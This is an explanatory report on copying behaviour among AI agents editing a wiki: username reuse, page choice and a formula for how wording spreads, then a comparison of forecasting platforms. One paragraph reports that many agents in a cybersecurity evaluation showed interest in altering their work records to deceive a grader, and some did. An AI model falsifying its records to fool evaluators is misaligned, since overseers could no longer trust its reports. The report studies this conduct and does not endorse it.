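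De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia (2026) analysed the public record of these edits in *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild*. After excluding known human accounts, they counted 13,661 edits under 3,099 names. They focused on the 1,201 names that had written on at least one page about a test. Simon (2026) gives higher totals in *The Crowd in the Machine*, with about 17,000 edits and more than 3,700 names, and notes that the investigators couldn't tell whether the agents were in training or under evaluation.

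The agents chose their own usernames, such as OpenAIResearchHelperMay08, but these revealed little about who was writing. An agent could change its name, and different agents sometimes used the same one. Half of the names that made more than one edit were active for two hours or less. Readers therefore had almost no track record by which to judge a contributor.

The names largely reused pieces of earlier ones. De Marzo and colleagues split them into pieces such as "Research" and "Helper" and found that only 6% of the pieces in a new name were new. If 20% of the last 30 names contained "Scout", about 20% of newcomers used it too. A simple simulation, in which newcomers copied pieces of recent names at random and invented a new piece 7% of the time, closely matched the real distribution.

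Agents chose which page to write on roughly in proportion to its share of the latest 100 edits. A page with a fifth of those edits had about a one in five chance of being chosen next. Among equally visible pages, the number of previous authors made little difference once a page had a few.

They also copied wording, such as whether to call the fourth round of a test "R4" or "#4". When the page an agent was writing on favoured one form and recent edits elsewhere favoured another, it followed the page 72% of the time. De Marzo and colleagues describe the chance that an agent uses form A as

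*μ*A + (1 − *μ*A − *μ*B) × *ρ*

where *ρ* is the share of earlier uses on the page that took form A. *μ*A is the chance of using A when the page contains only B, and *μ*B is the reverse. The two chances added up to 0.09 on average for terms invented on the wiki and 0.28 for habits such as capitalisation.

This rule gives the first writer lasting influence. Suppose two forms are otherwise equally likely, and the first writer on a page uses A. By the formula, A would on average account for about 84% of the first 100 uses if the form was an invented term, and 65% if it was a habit, so copying alone would make A look like the clear favourite.

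**Relying on each other's answers.** De Marzo and colleagues did not measure whether wrong answers spread in the same way. They might not have, because an agent could look up a statistic for itself, whereas a word invented on the wiki had no correct form to look up. But an agent short of time might have copied an answer from the page without checking it, which would have made the answer look better supported than it was. Simon suggests that researchers could use the public record to count how often agents corrected each other's claims and how often they repeated them.

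Another incident that Simon discusses gives clearer evidence of a shared mistake. About 1,200 OpenAI agents exchanged messages during a cybersecurity evaluation, and many believed that a grader would inspect the records of their work to check that they had solved the task legitimately. No such inspection took place. Agents confirmed the belief to each other, but in the recorded cases they were repeating one source, so their agreement added no evidence. At least a fifth expressed interest in altering their records to look good to the grader, and investigators found successful alterations in about 7% of those they examined.

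Identity was also a problem in that incident because anyone could post under any name. About 19 agents published cryptographic keys so that others could check whether the same key holder had signed later messages. Signatures can link messages to one source, as track-record weighting requires, but they can't show that the source is right. Simon, who works at Microsoft Security, relied on published investigations and could not see the agents' full transcripts.

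### Accuracy, difference and early errors

The four settings reward different things and give errors different ways to spread.

| Setting | Reward for accuracy | Reward for being different | How an early error could spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus tournaments | Yes, relative to other bots | Only if the difference proves accurate | Through shared models and news, since bots can't see open forecasts |
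| Numerai | Yes | Yes, if the difference improves the Meta Model | Through shared data and methods, or if participants share predictions |
| MoltBook | None for the tasks tested | None | Through posts, although most receive little discussion |
| Wikis | On the agents' own tests, but not for what they posted | None | Through pages that later agents read and copy |

Numerai is the only one of these platforms that pays contributors directly for how much they improve the combined forecast. At Metaculus, a bot earns more for being right when the others are wrong, but a bot with a mediocre score gets no credit for the fact that it would improve the team's median.

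An early error could spread most easily on the wikis, where agents saw each other's work and nobody scored what they posted. Metaculus avoids most of this risk by hiding bots' forecasts until a question closes, but this also prevents bots from correcting each other. None of the four settings lets named agents with established records see each other's current forecasts while rewarding them for accuracy, as the Good Judgment Project's teams did for people.
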